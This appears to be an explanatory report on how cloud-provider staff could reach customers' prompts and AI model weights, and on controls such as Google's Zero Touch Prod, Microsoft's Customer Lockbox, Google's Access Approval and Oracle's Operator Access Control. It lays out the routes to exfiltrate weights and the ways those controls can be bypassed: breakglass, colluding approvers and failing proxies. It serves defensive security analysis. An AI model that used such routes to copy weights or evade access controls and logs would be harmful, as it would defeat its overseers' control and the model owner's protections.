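# Cloud-provider staff access to hosted AI workloads and model weights

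## What cloud staff can reach when AI runs on rented machines

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and networks in a provider's data centres. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Oracle sells similar services, and smaller firms known as AI clouds or neoclouds mainly rent out the chips that AI models run on. Even the leading AI developers rent computing capacity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gets it from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes that list from the company's share prospectus, which reports commitments of at least $542 billion for future capacity and infrastructure.

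A cloud provider's employees and contractors (provider staff, or operators) replace broken parts on rented machines, update software, trace faults and answer support requests. Operator access is any ability of these people to read or change a customer's data, memory, keys or running software. It puts two main things at risk for an AI customer. The first is the prompts and outputs, the text that users send to a model and receive back. The second is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without paying its developer or being monitored by it. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference.

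*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties to an inference. The model owner trained or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) hidden from the other two. The data owner sends the prompts and wants nobody else to read them or the outputs. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the model or the data. One organisation can fill two of these roles. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records is both model owner and data owner, and Google is both model owner and service provider when it serves its Gemini models from its own cloud.

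### From the stored file to the answer

Google Cloud's *Data encryption* gives the usual terms for three kinds of encryption. Encryption at rest protects data on a disk, encryption in transit protects data moving between the customer and the provider or between two services, and encryption in use protects data while a server is computing on it. The first two are routine in commercial clouds, but encryption in use is much rarer for AI, and its absence explains most of what provider staff can reach.

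A model is stored in the cloud as one or more large files. Google Cloud's *Accelerate model downloads on GKE with NVIDIA Run:ai Model Streamer* uses the example of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion weights, which takes up 141 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per weight. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second network link could transfer it in about two minutes. The file is encrypted on the provider's disk, so a thief who takes only the disk cannot run the model.

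The key usually sits in a key service, a system that holds encryption keys and uses them on request without giving them out. In the common scheme, a data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts the data key. To load the model, the serving software sends the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the requester's permissions and returns the data key decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that access to the weights then depends on the key service's policy, so anyone who can edit that policy can in effect read the weights. The provider is still involved in decryption when the customer manages the key. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's model service, the customer can choose a customer-managed key for a custom model, but Bedrock then receives a grant to send decryption requests to the key service, according to AWS's *Encryption of custom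 models*.

Next, the weights are loaded onto the chips. According to the AI chipmaker NVIDIA, software reads them from storage into the main memory of the host (the physical server), then transfers them into the memory of the accelerator, the specialised chip, often a graphics processor (GPU), that runs the model. When a model comes from Azure's storage, according to Microsoft (2026), the default loader first downloads all of it to the server's local disk, which leaves one more copy.

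Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that the weights stay in accelerator memory in plaintext for as long as the service runs, and that the chip rereads them on each pass through the model. They consider inference more exposed than training for this reason. During training the weights keep changing and sit in a few closely managed clusters, whereas a finished model goes out in identical copies to many rented machines. Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its privacy documentation for models on Azure, promising encryption at rest for customers' fine-tuned models "when not deployed for inferencing".

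Ordinary inference needs unencrypted numbers because a model is a long series of multiplications and additions. In a simple layer, the chip computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W and b are weights, f is a fixed function, and y is the input to the next layer. If W or x were encrypted in the usual way, their product would be meaningless.

Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, avoids this in principle. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. In *Cerium* (2025), a framework for encrypted inference across several GPUs, the user encrypts the query and the server computes on it without decrypting it. The server still holds the weights in plaintext, so a model owner who rented it would gain no protection from its staff.

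A user's prompt is encrypted when it leaves their device, and a program at the other end must decrypt it before the model can use it. Often a front-end server belonging to the service provider does this and passes the readable prompt along. In a stricter design, only a hardware-protected area around the model can decrypt the prompt. The serving software then turns the text into numbers, the accelerator computes the output, and the output stays readable in memory until the software encrypts it to send it back.

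Text may also be kept after the request is finished. Some features store conversation histories for customers, and providers keep samples to detect abuse. On Azure, authorised Microsoft employees may read prompts and outputs that the monitoring system has flagged, or that belong to a potentially abusive pattern, after a team manager approves the request. Microsoft does not pass this text to OpenAI or the other model makers. Bedrock has a stricter rule for Anthropic's newest models. AWS's *Data retention* requires customers of Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 to let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic does not receive the text. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, and exempts some enterprise customers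 from retention until the end of 2026. Many other models on Bedrock, including Claude Opus 4.8, permit no retention.

### Routes open to provider staff

Two pieces of the provider's software matter here. The hypervisor is the program on a host that creates virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and isolates them from each other. The control plane is the set of administrative systems the provider uses to start, copy, move, reconfigure and delete customers' resources.

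Logging in to the host as an administrator is the most direct route because it gives access to the hypervisor and, through it, to memory. The 2017 conference talk *Blinded Random Block Corruptions* stated that a hypervisor lets a hosting facility's administrator read the memory of any guest machine. Encrypting all the memory under a single key does not help, since the hardware decrypts it for the administrator as well. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI developer's encrypted hosting service, makes the same assumption about infrastructure providers. Providers can design servers to close this route. AWS states that its Nitro servers have no mechanism for anyone to log in to the host, read a customer's memory or reach data on encrypted disks, and that maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged administrative commands.

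Copying a disk is easier but less useful. Staff might take a snapshot in software or pull a drive from a rack, but either way they get encrypted data and also need the key. Published accounts differ in emphasis on how far staff can use the provider's key service. Microsoft says its employees cannot directly access customer-managed keys, because these stay in its key vault. Pattern Labs and Anthropic hold that a provider essentially has access to any key service it runs, physically and over the network, and could bypass the policies that guard it. Both can be true, because a person with enough control over the vault may be able to make it decrypt a file even if nobody can take a key out.

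The control plane offers a way to reach the weights without reading memory. It can be used to duplicate machines and change security policies. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an intruder with a customer's administrator account finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the matching key, and uses a simple policy edit to give the account permission to decrypt them. Provider staff with equivalent power over the account could follow the same steps.

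Staff can also change the software that handles the data. Providers regularly update hypervisors, firmware and, where they run the model themselves, the program that loads it. An altered version could copy weights or record prompts while the service kept running normally. Some providers also place management programs, called agents, inside customers' virtual machines, which gives them access there too. Publishing the source code only partly solves this, because whoever builds the program can add something to it. Attestation, a signed record from the hardware of which software it is running, gives customers a way to detect altered software.

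When a customer reports a fault, a cloud engineer can get temporary access rights to investigate it. Microsoft reports that its engineers can resolve most support cases without access to the platform. For some services, it lets the customer approve access when engineers do need it, an arrangement known as a lockbox.

Finally, technicians handle the hardware. Microsoft separates their work from that of its software engineers and doesn't give them encryption keys to the drives they replace. This protects data well if a drive is stolen, but it does less to protect data in memory or on the connections between chips, where it may be in plaintext. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which an observer of the traffic between host and GPU reconstructed a neural network without loss. Such an attack takes skill and equipment and is far less likely than the misuse of an administrator's account,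 but software permissions don't prevent it.

### Three hosting arrangements

These routes depend on what the customer rents. With a virtual machine, the customer chooses the operating system and the inference software, and the provider controls everything underneath. The customer may instead rent a whole server, often called bare metal, and run the operating system on it with no provider hypervisor in between. Jain and colleagues analyse this kind of customer, who controls the serving software while the provider controls the hardware, the links between accelerators and the surrounding network. The network matters because data centres use it to manage servers remotely, below the operating system.

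In a model service, such as Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Azure's AI services, the customer sends prompts to an address instead of renting a machine. Microsoft, for example, supplies both the hosting infrastructure and the access point for models in its serverless deployments. On Bedrock, AWS places the models in deployment accounts that it runs and that the model makers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. This prevents the model maker from reading the data owner's prompts there, but it also means the model maker has to rely on AWS to guard the weights.

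In the ordinary case, without confidential computing (processing inside attested, hardware-protected memory) and without special limits on staff, the routes divide as follows.

| Route | Rented virtual machine | Whole rented server | Model service run by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the host | Yes | No, unless the customer leaves the provider an account | Yes |
| Reading memory | Yes, through the hypervisor | Only through hardware, chip links or the management network | Yes, through the host or the serving software |
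| Copying a disk | Yes, but useless without the key | Yes, but useless without the key | Yes, and the service already has permission to decrypt |
| Using the key service | Yes, if the provider runs it | Yes, if the provider runs it | Yes; the service needs it to load the model |
| Changing permissions through the control plane | Yes | Yes, for cloud storage, keys and networks | Yes, for every part of the service |
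| Deploying altered software | Hypervisor, firmware and any agents | Firmware and the images that servers start from | The entire serving system |
| Opening a support session | Yes | Yes, mainly for hardware faults | Yes, including on the model service itself |
| Touching the hardware | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Renting a whole server therefore removes the easiest routes to memory, but the customer has to secure and update the operating system. It does little to protect keys and storage if the customer keeps both with the same provider. The provider can also switch the machine off under any of the three arrangements. Cohere counts this as a remaining risk even in its encrypted service, where the infrastructure operator cannot read the prompts but can still stop or restart the environment.

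### Four threats

The same route can serve very different people, and a safeguard that works against one of them may be irrelevant to another.

A rogue employee acts against the employer's wishes and has to get past colleagues. Rules that split a task between several people make this harder. The technician who can remove a drive does not have the decryption key, and the engineer who needs access must request it, which leaves a record. A rogue employee is also easy to identify afterwards and has a job to lose.

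An outsider who takes over staff privileges has the same permissions as staff but less reason to fear a record of their actions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways to obtain these privileges, including tricking an authorised user, compromising a workstation, finding a leaked access token and recruiting an insider. An attacker who controls several accounts may be able to both request access and approve the request. The most useful defence is to limit the permissions available to steal, so temporary access is better than permanent administrator rights.

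If a cloud provider's own management wanted a customer's weights, the people who grant approvals and keep the logs would be working for the party that wanted them. Every route in the table would be available at once, including the hardware. The largest providers could have a motive, because they develop their own AI models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are competitors as well as suppliers, and that they may put their own computing needs first or gain insight into its business. The reported warning does not cover copying weights, and a provider caught doing that would endanger its contracts with every other customer. The deterrents are commercial and legal, however. To prevent copying technically, a customer needs a control that the provider cannot override, such as a key held by someone else.

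A government order legally requires the company to hand over data, and secrecy rules may stop it from telling the customer. Staff approvals offer little protection because the employees who carry out the order are authorised to do so. Microsoft explains the limits on its engineers and technicians in its guidance, but refers readers to a separate report for law enforcement requests. The data the government obtains depends on which courts have power over the provider and whether the provider can produce the data in readable form.

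## Google: misuse by staff and production without direct human access

Both employees acting for their own purposes and companies acting deliberately have read customers' private data, and a few cases are public. These cases help in judging safeguards because they show which permissions people used and how others discovered the access.

### Recorded misuse

In 2010 Google fired David Barksdale, a 27-year-old site reliability engineer, for breaking its internal privacy policies. The company confirmed the dismissal but not the details, which came from the gossip website Gawker. Barksdale allegedly accessed information about four teenagers he had met through a Seattle technology group, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fires employee for snooping on users*. Site reliability engineers keep Google's live services running, and the job gave him access to databases of emails, chat logs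 and other user data, as CRN's *Google Engineer Fired In Teen Cyber-Stalking, Privacy Flap* reports.

The Independent's *Google engineer fired for snooping on emails* reports that the dismissal followed complaints from parents and children. According to Gawker, whose account CRN repeats, the snooping started months before Google learned of it. Google confirmed it had fired one other employee for a similar breach and promised to monitor its staff more closely.

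Broader figures come from an internal Google document leaked to the technology news site Motherboard. *Leaked Document Says Google Fired Dozens of Employees for Data Misuse* reports that Google fired 36 employees for security-related reasons in 2020. The person who supplied the document put the totals at 26 for 2019 and 18 for 2018. Most of the allegations did not concern spying on users. In 2020, 86 percent included mishandling of confidential information, such as sending internal material to outsiders. Ten percent concerned misuse of systems, down from 13 percent in 2019. That category can include reading, altering or deleting data belonging to users or other employees.

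These figures became public through the leak. The percentages refer to allegations, so they do not show how many people Google fired for reading user data. Google told Motherboard that the cases mostly concerned corporate information and that it tells its employees the number and outcome of its investigations.

Microsoft's search of a blogger's email in 2012 was a company decision. That September, according to the digital rights group EFF, Microsoft's security team received a tip that an anonymous French blogger had some of the company's source code. The blogger had written to the tipster through Hotmail, which Microsoft owned, so Microsoft searched the account for the source of the leak. Its Office of Legal Compliance approved the search, which the later criminal complaint called a "content pull". The investigation led to Alex Kibkalo, a former Microsoft software architect who had worked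 in Lebanon.

The search became public about a year and a half later through court documents in the case against Kibkalo (ITPro, *Microsoft reacts to Outlook.com search fears*). Microsoft first promised to consult an outside lawyer, a former judge, before any similar search (Nakashima, 2014, *Microsoft says it snooped on Hotmail to track leak*). A week later it promised to stop inspecting customers' private content when it suspected theft of its own property, and to refer such cases to law enforcement instead. It maintained that its terms of service had allowed the 2012 search. The investigators had the company's permission throughout, so a system that looks for staff breaking internal rules would have had nothing to detect.

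### Zero Touch Production

Google has since published detailed accounts of how it restricts its own engineers, which cover accidents as much as misconduct. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) first describes an engineer who mistypes a name and disrupts the wrong group of machines. It then describes a malicious engineer, or an attacker with an engineer's credentials, who deliberately shuts down a service.

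Google runs most of its production systems, the live systems that serve users, on Borg, which distributes programs across its machines. Each program runs under a production role, and people who belong to that role can read, change or delete its data and run code with its authority. In the older arrangement, the engineers responsible for a service belonged to its role permanently.

Czapiński and Wolafka use a calculation to show why giving engineers powerful access becomes dangerous as a company grows. They assume 14 engineers per service, which makes 1,400 people with that access across 100 services. If each has a probability p of making a mistake that causes a major outage, the chance of at least one outage among n people is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1 percent, the chance is just under 1.4 percent for one team and more than 75 percent for all 1,400 people. The value of p is only an illustration,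 but the same reasoning applies to the chance that somebody in the group is dishonest or is tricked.

Zero Touch Production, or Zero Touch Prod, is Google's rule for reducing this exposure. Every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency route called "breakglass".

*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, a conference talk by Beekley and Bird (2022), describes how the speakers' team applies the rule. Automation makes most changes. Where it can't, an engineer uses a tool that guides the process and limits what can go wrong. If no tool fits, the engineer sends a colleague the exact command and the reason for it, and approval allows that command to run once. Breakglass is for emergencies in which the other methods are unavailable or unsuitable.

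The team still changes a few passwords and keys by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automating the job would save only a couple of hours a year. After it began enforcing the order of preference at the start of 2022, its use of colleague-approved manual access fell by half compared with the year before, and nobody on the team kept a standing permission to act alone. Beekley and Bird, who work in privacy and security, caution that other Google teams may do things differently.

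### Proxies and approvals

Engineers who do need to run a command usually send it through a safe proxy, a program that stands between them and the live system. Google works through an example in its 2020 book on secure and reliable systems, in which an engineer wants to stop a program running on Borg:

1. The engineer sends the command to the proxy, because the server rejects direct administrative connections outside emergencies.
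2. The proxy logs the request and checks that the engineer belongs to the administrators' group.
3. The proxy waits for approval from a member of another group, the lead administrators.
4. After approval, the proxy runs the command and sends back the result.

The third step is multi-party authorization, which requires at least one other person to approve a sensitive action. Proxies can also limit the rate of requests. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that this prevents someone from copying user data in bulk, even if each request looks acceptable.

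Some work needs broader access than a list of commands allows. *How Google protects its production services*, last updated in June 2024, describes how engineers get this access. Engineers who are eligible for a production role do not belong to it by default. They can request temporary membership, which requires a reason and a colleague's approval and typically lasts less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency.

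Google's strictest rules apply to what it calls foundational services, such as the systems that manage identities and permissions for all its other products. Even in an emergency, no employee may access these services alone unless the normal means of access have failed and Google is locked out.

### Binary Authorization for Borg

Without a further check, an engineer could bypass controls on commands by running the same command from a program. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (2024) describes the check that prevents this.

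When a programmer submits a change to Google's central code store, at least one other engineer must approve it. An isolated build system then turns the source code into a runnable program and signs a certificate listing the source code, other components and settings used, along with a cryptographic hash of the finished program. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Google can therefore trace a running program to its source and detect whether anyone has modified it since the build.

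Before starting the program, Borg checks it against the service's policy, which by default requires submitted code, a traceable build and submitted settings. The settings matter because a harmless program can become harmful if someone points it at the wrong data. Programs that pass receive the credential they need to identify themselves to other Google services. The check applies even when the person starting the program has permission to do so. A second process runs at least once a day and alerts the service's owners to programs that no longer comply.

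Services without access to sensitive data can have looser policies, and other services can occasionally obtain an approved exemption. Google also says that human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says it uses other controls there but does not describe them. Google runs unreviewed programs on separate machines from programs that handle user data, because an attacker could otherwise use a flaw in the operating system to move from one program to another on the same machine.

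In June 2024 Google reported that many production services used the highest levels of both the access controls and the code checks, and that it was still making adoption easier for the rest. Its examples were Filestore, Cloud SQL, Borg and Spanner, which are storage, database and infrastructure systems. None is an AI service, so a customer can't assume from this list that the software serving a model has the same protection.

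### One engineer and one stored file

Suppose a site reliability engineer at Google wants to read a customer's file in Google Cloud, perhaps the weights of a fine-tuned model, and the storage service fully applies all these controls.

The engineer first tries to open the file from an ordinary staff account. This fails because Google Cloud denies its personnel access to customer data by default. It allows access for legitimate reasons, such as answering a customer's support request or recovering from an outage.

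Next the engineer tries the proxy, which might immediately run a command that shows how much storage is in use, because policies can let safe commands through. Google treats reading data as risky, so the proxy holds that request until a colleague approves it, and the engineer also has to give a reason. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in the 2020 book, recommends a structured reference such as a customer case number. Software can then check that the file belongs to the customer who opened the case, so an invented number, or a real one from another customer, would fail. Customers can also require their own approval for such access, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls*.

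The engineer could ask for temporary membership of the storage service's production role. A colleague must again approve the request, and for a sensitive service there must also be a current emergency. If the colleague agrees, the engineer has broad access for several hours. Google monitors what people do with such grants, and for its most sensitive roles it reviews every grant by hand afterwards.

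An engineer could also write a program to copy the file. Borg would reject the program if the engineer were outside the storage team, since only the people responsible for a service can start programs under its identity. An engineer on the storage team would still need a reviewer to approve the code, but might hide the copying inside a larger, useful-looking change. If the reviewer missed it, the program would pass every later check. The source code would remain as evidence, because Google keeps it for at least 18 months.

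The engineer could also skip the review by setting an emergency flag when starting the program. Borg would run it, and Google's central security team and the storage team would receive an alert. The log would include the engineer's stated reason and a reference to a copy of the code. Google would therefore very likely identify the engineer, but the program might finish copying the file before anyone read the alert.

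The last option is to log in to the server, which most Google staff cannot do. The few teams that maintain low-level systems can, but they need another person's approval. Google keeps special keys for lockouts offline, on hardware designed to resist tampering, and records the full session when anyone uses them.

These rules would therefore make it much harder for an employee with Barksdale's job to read private data unnoticed. An engineer acting alone would have to deceive a colleague or set off an alarm.

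### The 13 percent estimate

Google's published estimate of the benefit of Zero Touch Production concerns outages. Czapiński and Wolafka explained the method in October 2019. Google set criteria for which outages the approach could affect, then applied them to a sample of post-mortems, the written reviews that follow outages. It extrapolated the results to all its post-mortems and concluded that the approach could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages in scope. The expected savings were well above the cost of adoption.

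Google's 2020 book repeats the figure but applies it to all outages the company evaluated, which may be a wider group. The 2019 slides give neither the sample size nor a margin of error. The estimate also depends on Google's own judgements about what would have happened under the rules it was introducing. It is reasonable evidence that the controls prevent accidents, but it doesn't measure how often they stop employees from reading private data, which is what matters to a customer worried about prompts or weights.

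### Colluding and careless approvers

Two employees who collude can defeat a rule that requires two people. *Deploying Code* (Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues), another chapter of the 2020 book, lists collusion as a limit of code review. A second approver still makes an attack harder and more likely to fail, because the attacker has to recruit or deceive someone who may report it.

An honest approver can also let a bad request through. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who is uncomfortable refusing a manager or someone standing over their desk. They argue that multi-party authorization has little value unless people can say no, and suggest letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards or auditing a share of approvals independently.

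Approvers may also share a technical weakness. If everyone uses the same kind of centrally managed computer, an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over several, including an approver's. Barrett and colleagues propose that the person making a very risky request also confirm it on a secured phone. This helps against stolen access but not against a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request.

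Careless review is harder to detect. Binary Authorization for Borg can verify that a second engineer approved a change, but not that the engineer understood it. Spradlin and colleagues warn that review can turn into rubber-stamping when reviewers don't understand the details. AI has made this problem more pressing. *AI in SRE*, a Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on AI in production, says that line-by-line review cannot keep up with four to ten times as much code, and that trying to maintain it tires reviewers and leads to rubber-stamping.

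They propose that people review designs, intentions and policies before AI writes the code. An AI agent isolated from the one that wrote the code would then define the tests or review the output. This could catch more mistakes than an exhausted engineer would. It would also make protection against a hidden data-copying routine depend increasingly on whether the reviewing agent detects it.

### AI agents in production

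Google now also lets AI agents make some changes to live systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe AI Operator, an agent that investigates alerts and chooses a remedy. It needs a person's approval for critical operations but acts without approval in minor incidents. A separate control system checks its proposed actions, and engineers can pause all agents at once.

AI agents raise the same access questions as employees. Malesevic and Heiser write in *AI in SRE*, a Google blog post, that agents must meet the same security and privacy requirements as people. They also write that AI systems need continuous access to production data to make good decisions, but do not specify whether that data includes customers' content or only measurements and logs.

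Papapanagiotou and colleagues require each agent to have its own identity and to receive permissions only when a task needs them, so an agent should not inherit the standing permissions of the engineer who built it. Temporary membership applies the same principle to staff. Agents differ from staff mainly in speed. A manipulated agent could do a lot of damage before a person intervened, so Google also limits how fast agents can act.

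### Emergency routes and the people who maintain the controls

Google needs a way around its controls, known as breakglass, in case they fail. If a faulty update made the approval system reject everyone, for example, engineers could not repair it without breakglass. Barrett and colleagues recommend limiting breakglass mainly to the site reliability team. They also recommend specific rooms with extra physical security for one kind of emergency access.

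Google relies heavily on records to discourage misuse of these routes. Beekley and Bird say that a separate team asks for an explanation each time someone on their team uses the emergency process. The team also practises the process regularly so that it will work when needed. However, Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many tools that record interactive sessions, and that even a complete transcript may be hard to interpret. Records are also less likely to deter an employee who is about to leave.

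The staff who run the controls also pose a risk. In an intermediate design that Czapiński and Wolafka show, the proxy restricts the engineers who run a service, but the proxy's own engineers can still access user data without a second person's approval. The final design adds another proxy so that they need approval too.

The fallbacks for outages partly undo these controls. If the approval service is down, an engineer can request to act alone by giving a written reason, which should alert security staff. If the proxy is down, engineers can request temporary membership of the relevant production groups, which restores the older kind of direct access. The proxy team can also switch on an emergency mode that stores audit logs locally. Anyone who can make the control system fail might therefore get easier access to the data.

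Spradlin and colleagues say the most challenging step in securing an automated system is locking it against its own administrators. They advise looking for every way an administrator could make a change without review, including by directly editing the build system's settings. Google says it uses automated requirements and manual checks to tightly control the components that enforce Binary Authorization for Borg, but its public description gives few details.

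These controls would not prevent Google's management from ordering a search like Microsoft's, since an authorised search could follow every rule. Customers also have little ability to check the internal controls themselves. Google shares data on how far its systems comply with Binary Authorization for Borg only with its own teams.

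## Microsoft, Google and Oracle: customer approval and logs of staff access

Under Google's internal controls, a colleague approves an engineer's access request without involving the customer, and the record stays inside the company. Microsoft, Google and Oracle each offer a way for customers to approve access before staff open their data or to receive a log of staff access. The products are Microsoft's Customer Lockbox, Google's Access Transparency and Access Approval, and Oracle's Operator Access Control.

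### One support ticket at Microsoft

Suppose a bank runs a document-search assistant on Azure with an OpenAI model, and the assistant starts returning errors. A bank employee can't fix them and opens a support ticket. Microsoft describes the next steps if the bank has turned on Customer Lockbox, which requires a support plan at the Developer level or above.

An Azure support engineer first tries to solve the problem with standard tools and the data that the service generates about its own operation. If these are not enough, the engineer, or another one if the ticket has moved to a different team, asks a just-in-time access system for extra permissions. The system checks which resources the request covers, what level of permission it would grant, and how the requester signed in. A Microsoft manager may also have to approve the request, depending on the rules for that kind of access.

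The bank hears about the request only if it requires direct access to customer data, in which case the bank's designated approvers get an email with a link. For access to particular resources, the approver is an owner of the bank's Azure subscription or someone with a lockbox role. Requests about the bank's whole directory of users and permissions have required approval from a global administrator, the most powerful role a customer has. Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that Microsoft has introduced a narrower role that should replace the global administrator for these approvals.

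The approver can open the original ticket to see why Microsoft wants access. The engineer gets access only if an approver agrees within four days, and only for the period stated in the request.

Approvers must hold their roles before Microsoft creates the request. This can cause problems for companies that, as a precaution, let administrators activate powerful roles only when they need them. If no subscription owner has an active role when the request arrives, activating one afterwards does not help.

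The bank's Azure activity log then has entries for the request's creation and for its approval, denial or expiry. These entries record the decision on access, but not the commands the engineer ran or the files they opened. Microsoft's product for customers with sovereignty requirements has separate transparency logs, which show when engineers used just-in-time access and what data they could have seen. For more detail, customers have to use the logging features of the individual services.

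### No standing access

The lockbox builds on a policy that Microsoft calls zero standing access. By default, Microsoft engineers have no permission to read customer content and no privileged access to production systems. When they need access, the just-in-time service grants permission for particular operations and a limited time. Engineers use a separate administrative account on a specially secured workstation, and Microsoft monitors requests and approvals for unusual patterns.

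This policy applies whether or not the customer uses the lockbox. A customer who uses it can veto a request, but only one that Microsoft's process has identified as needing direct access to customer data. If the customer does not use it, the decision stays within Microsoft.

The lockbox gives the customer a chance to recognise an odd request from an intruder using a stolen staff account. But a request with no matching support ticket does not prove an attack, because Microsoft also sends lockbox requests for problems it has found itself.

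### Google's logs and approvals

Google logs staff access separately from asking customers to approve it. Its logging product, Access Transparency, became generally available in 2018 for six services, according to eWeek's *Google’s Cloud Access Transparency Logs Now Generally Available* (2018). It now covers well over a hundred services and is on by default for every organisation that uses Google Cloud.

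Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs* gives a sample entry in which someone in Google's engineering job family, with a desk in the United States but working from Canada, used an internal tool to read a file in a customer's storage. The entry contains the file's name, the time and the number of the support case that justified the access, but not the employee's name. The logging system received the entry 13 seconds after it was written.

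Each entry has one of five reasons:

- The customer asked for support.
- Google was troubleshooting or maintaining a service on its own initiative.
- Google was responding to a production alert or a suspected outage.
- Google was reviewing security, fraud, abuse or compliance.
- Google was responding to a legal request.

If a log entry gives a support request as the reason for access, the customer can check the case number against its own tickets. Customers can't do this for Google's internal investigations, because Google does not share those ticket numbers. An entry labelled "data read" means that the employee's permission could reach customer data, but does not confirm that the employee read any.

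These logs now include access by AI agents as well as by human staff. If an entry's job title is "Support Agent", an AI agent made the access, and the location fields are empty.

Customers can turn on Access Approval to require their permission before Google staff gain access, and can choose which services it applies to. Google then has to send a request by email or automated message and wait for an authorised administrator to agree. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* explains that a cryptographic signature protects each request against alteration, and that the customer can revoke an approval while it is active. The customer can also choose to approve only requests that come from its own support cases.

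If the customer does not answer, Google Cloud continues to deny access. An approval ends when it expires or when its reason no longer applies, such as when the support case closes. Google Cloud says it treats a request with no activity for 14 days as dismissed.

Requiring customer approval for staff access can slow repairs. Google warns that waiting for approval may greatly lengthen support times, and its service guarantees do not cover any resulting disruption. It advises against using Access Approval for projects that need high availability and fast support. A company whose product depends on continuous inference would therefore have to choose between the power to refuse staff access and faster repairs.

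### Oracle's limits on commands

Oracle sets tighter limits than Microsoft or Google on what an engineer can do after logging in. It released Operator Access Control in May 2021, according to Oracle's *Exadata Cloud@Customer* (2021). The product mainly protects Exadata, a line of database machines that Oracle runs in its own cloud or in the customer's data centre.

Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (2026) describes software that first removes the accounts and network routes that Oracle staff could use to log in to the machines. An engineer who needs access requests it for a specific period and level of privilege. After approval, the software creates a temporary account that works only with that engineer's hardware security key. When the period ends, the software deletes the account, its files and any programs it started.

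There are five levels of privilege:

| Level | What the engineer can do | Risk to customer data, according to Oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane servers only | Maintain the servers that link an Exadata rack in the customer's data centre to Oracle's cloud | The level blocks access to customer machines and databases |
| System diagnostics | Read system logs and run diagnostic commands | None |
| Maintenance with restart | Change system settings and take the whole system offline | None |
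| Virtual machine control | Stop and reconfigure the customer's virtual machines and reach their disks | Significant, though databases that Oracle's automation creates stay encrypted |
| Full system access | Run any command on every system outside the customer's virtual machines | Exposure that can persist after the session |

At the first four levels, the operating system confines the engineer to certain files and an approved list of commands. An engineer diagnosing a fault can't copy a customer's disk, because the temporary account has no command for it. Full system access removes these limits, and Oracle asks for it when it needs to repair drivers, hardware or machines that won't start.

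The log records every command and keystroke under the individual engineer's account, and usually reaches the customer within 30 seconds. A customer with Exadata in its own data centre can also send the log straight to its own server. If something looks wrong, the customer can revoke access, which ends the connection and stops the engineer's programs.

Customers need staff on duty to watch a session live. Oracle says it can maintain service quality if the customer answers an access request within 15 minutes. A slower answer may disrupt the service, and Oracle may exclude that disruption from its availability calculations. Customers who can't respond that quickly can approve some levels of access in advance, or approve all requests during maintenance windows. With advance approval, the command limits and logs still work, but the customer learns of the access only after Oracle has obtained it.

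Support staff around the world work in shifts, so a long repair may pass to another engineer. The new engineer receives a separate account with the same approved limits, and the customer receives a notice of the change.

### The products compared

| | Microsoft Customer Lockbox | Google Access Transparency | Google Access Approval | Oracle Operator Access Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A subscription owner, lockbox approver or administrator at the customer, after Microsoft's own checks | No customer approval | An authorised administrator at the customer | The customer, case by case or in advance |
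| What the log contains | Creation, approval, denial and expiry of requests | Action, resource, time, reason, and the staff member's job family and location | History of approved, dismissed, revoked and expired requests | Commands and keystrokes for each engineer, logins and the steps of each request |
| How late it arrives | Microsoft's guide gives no figure | Near real time | The request comes before the access, except in automatic approvals | Usually within 30 seconds |
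| Services covered | 42 Azure services in June 2026 | Well over 100 | A somewhat shorter list | Dedicated Exadata and Autonomous databases, and Compute Cloud@Customer |
| If the customer does not answer | The request expires after four days without access | Does not apply | Access stays denied, and the request lapses after 14 days without activity | No access unless the customer approved it in advance |

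Topedia is the source of the Azure count, and Google Cloud's *Access Transparency and Access Approval* describes the logs as near real-time.

### Access without approval

Microsoft does not send a lockbox request in an emergency that requires urgent action to restore a service or prevent loss of customer data, or when it investigates a security or abuse incident. Microsoft says such events are rare and usually do not require access to customer data. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analysis firm, also warns customers that Microsoft can bypass the lockbox in emergencies or for legal reasons.

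Google can automatically approve an Access Approval request during an urgent outage, but it marks the request as auto-approved in the customer's record. Customers in certain European and partner-run sovereign arrangements do not have automatic approval. A Google customer should therefore at least learn of emergency access, whereas a Microsoft customer gets no lockbox request to review or refuse in an emergency.

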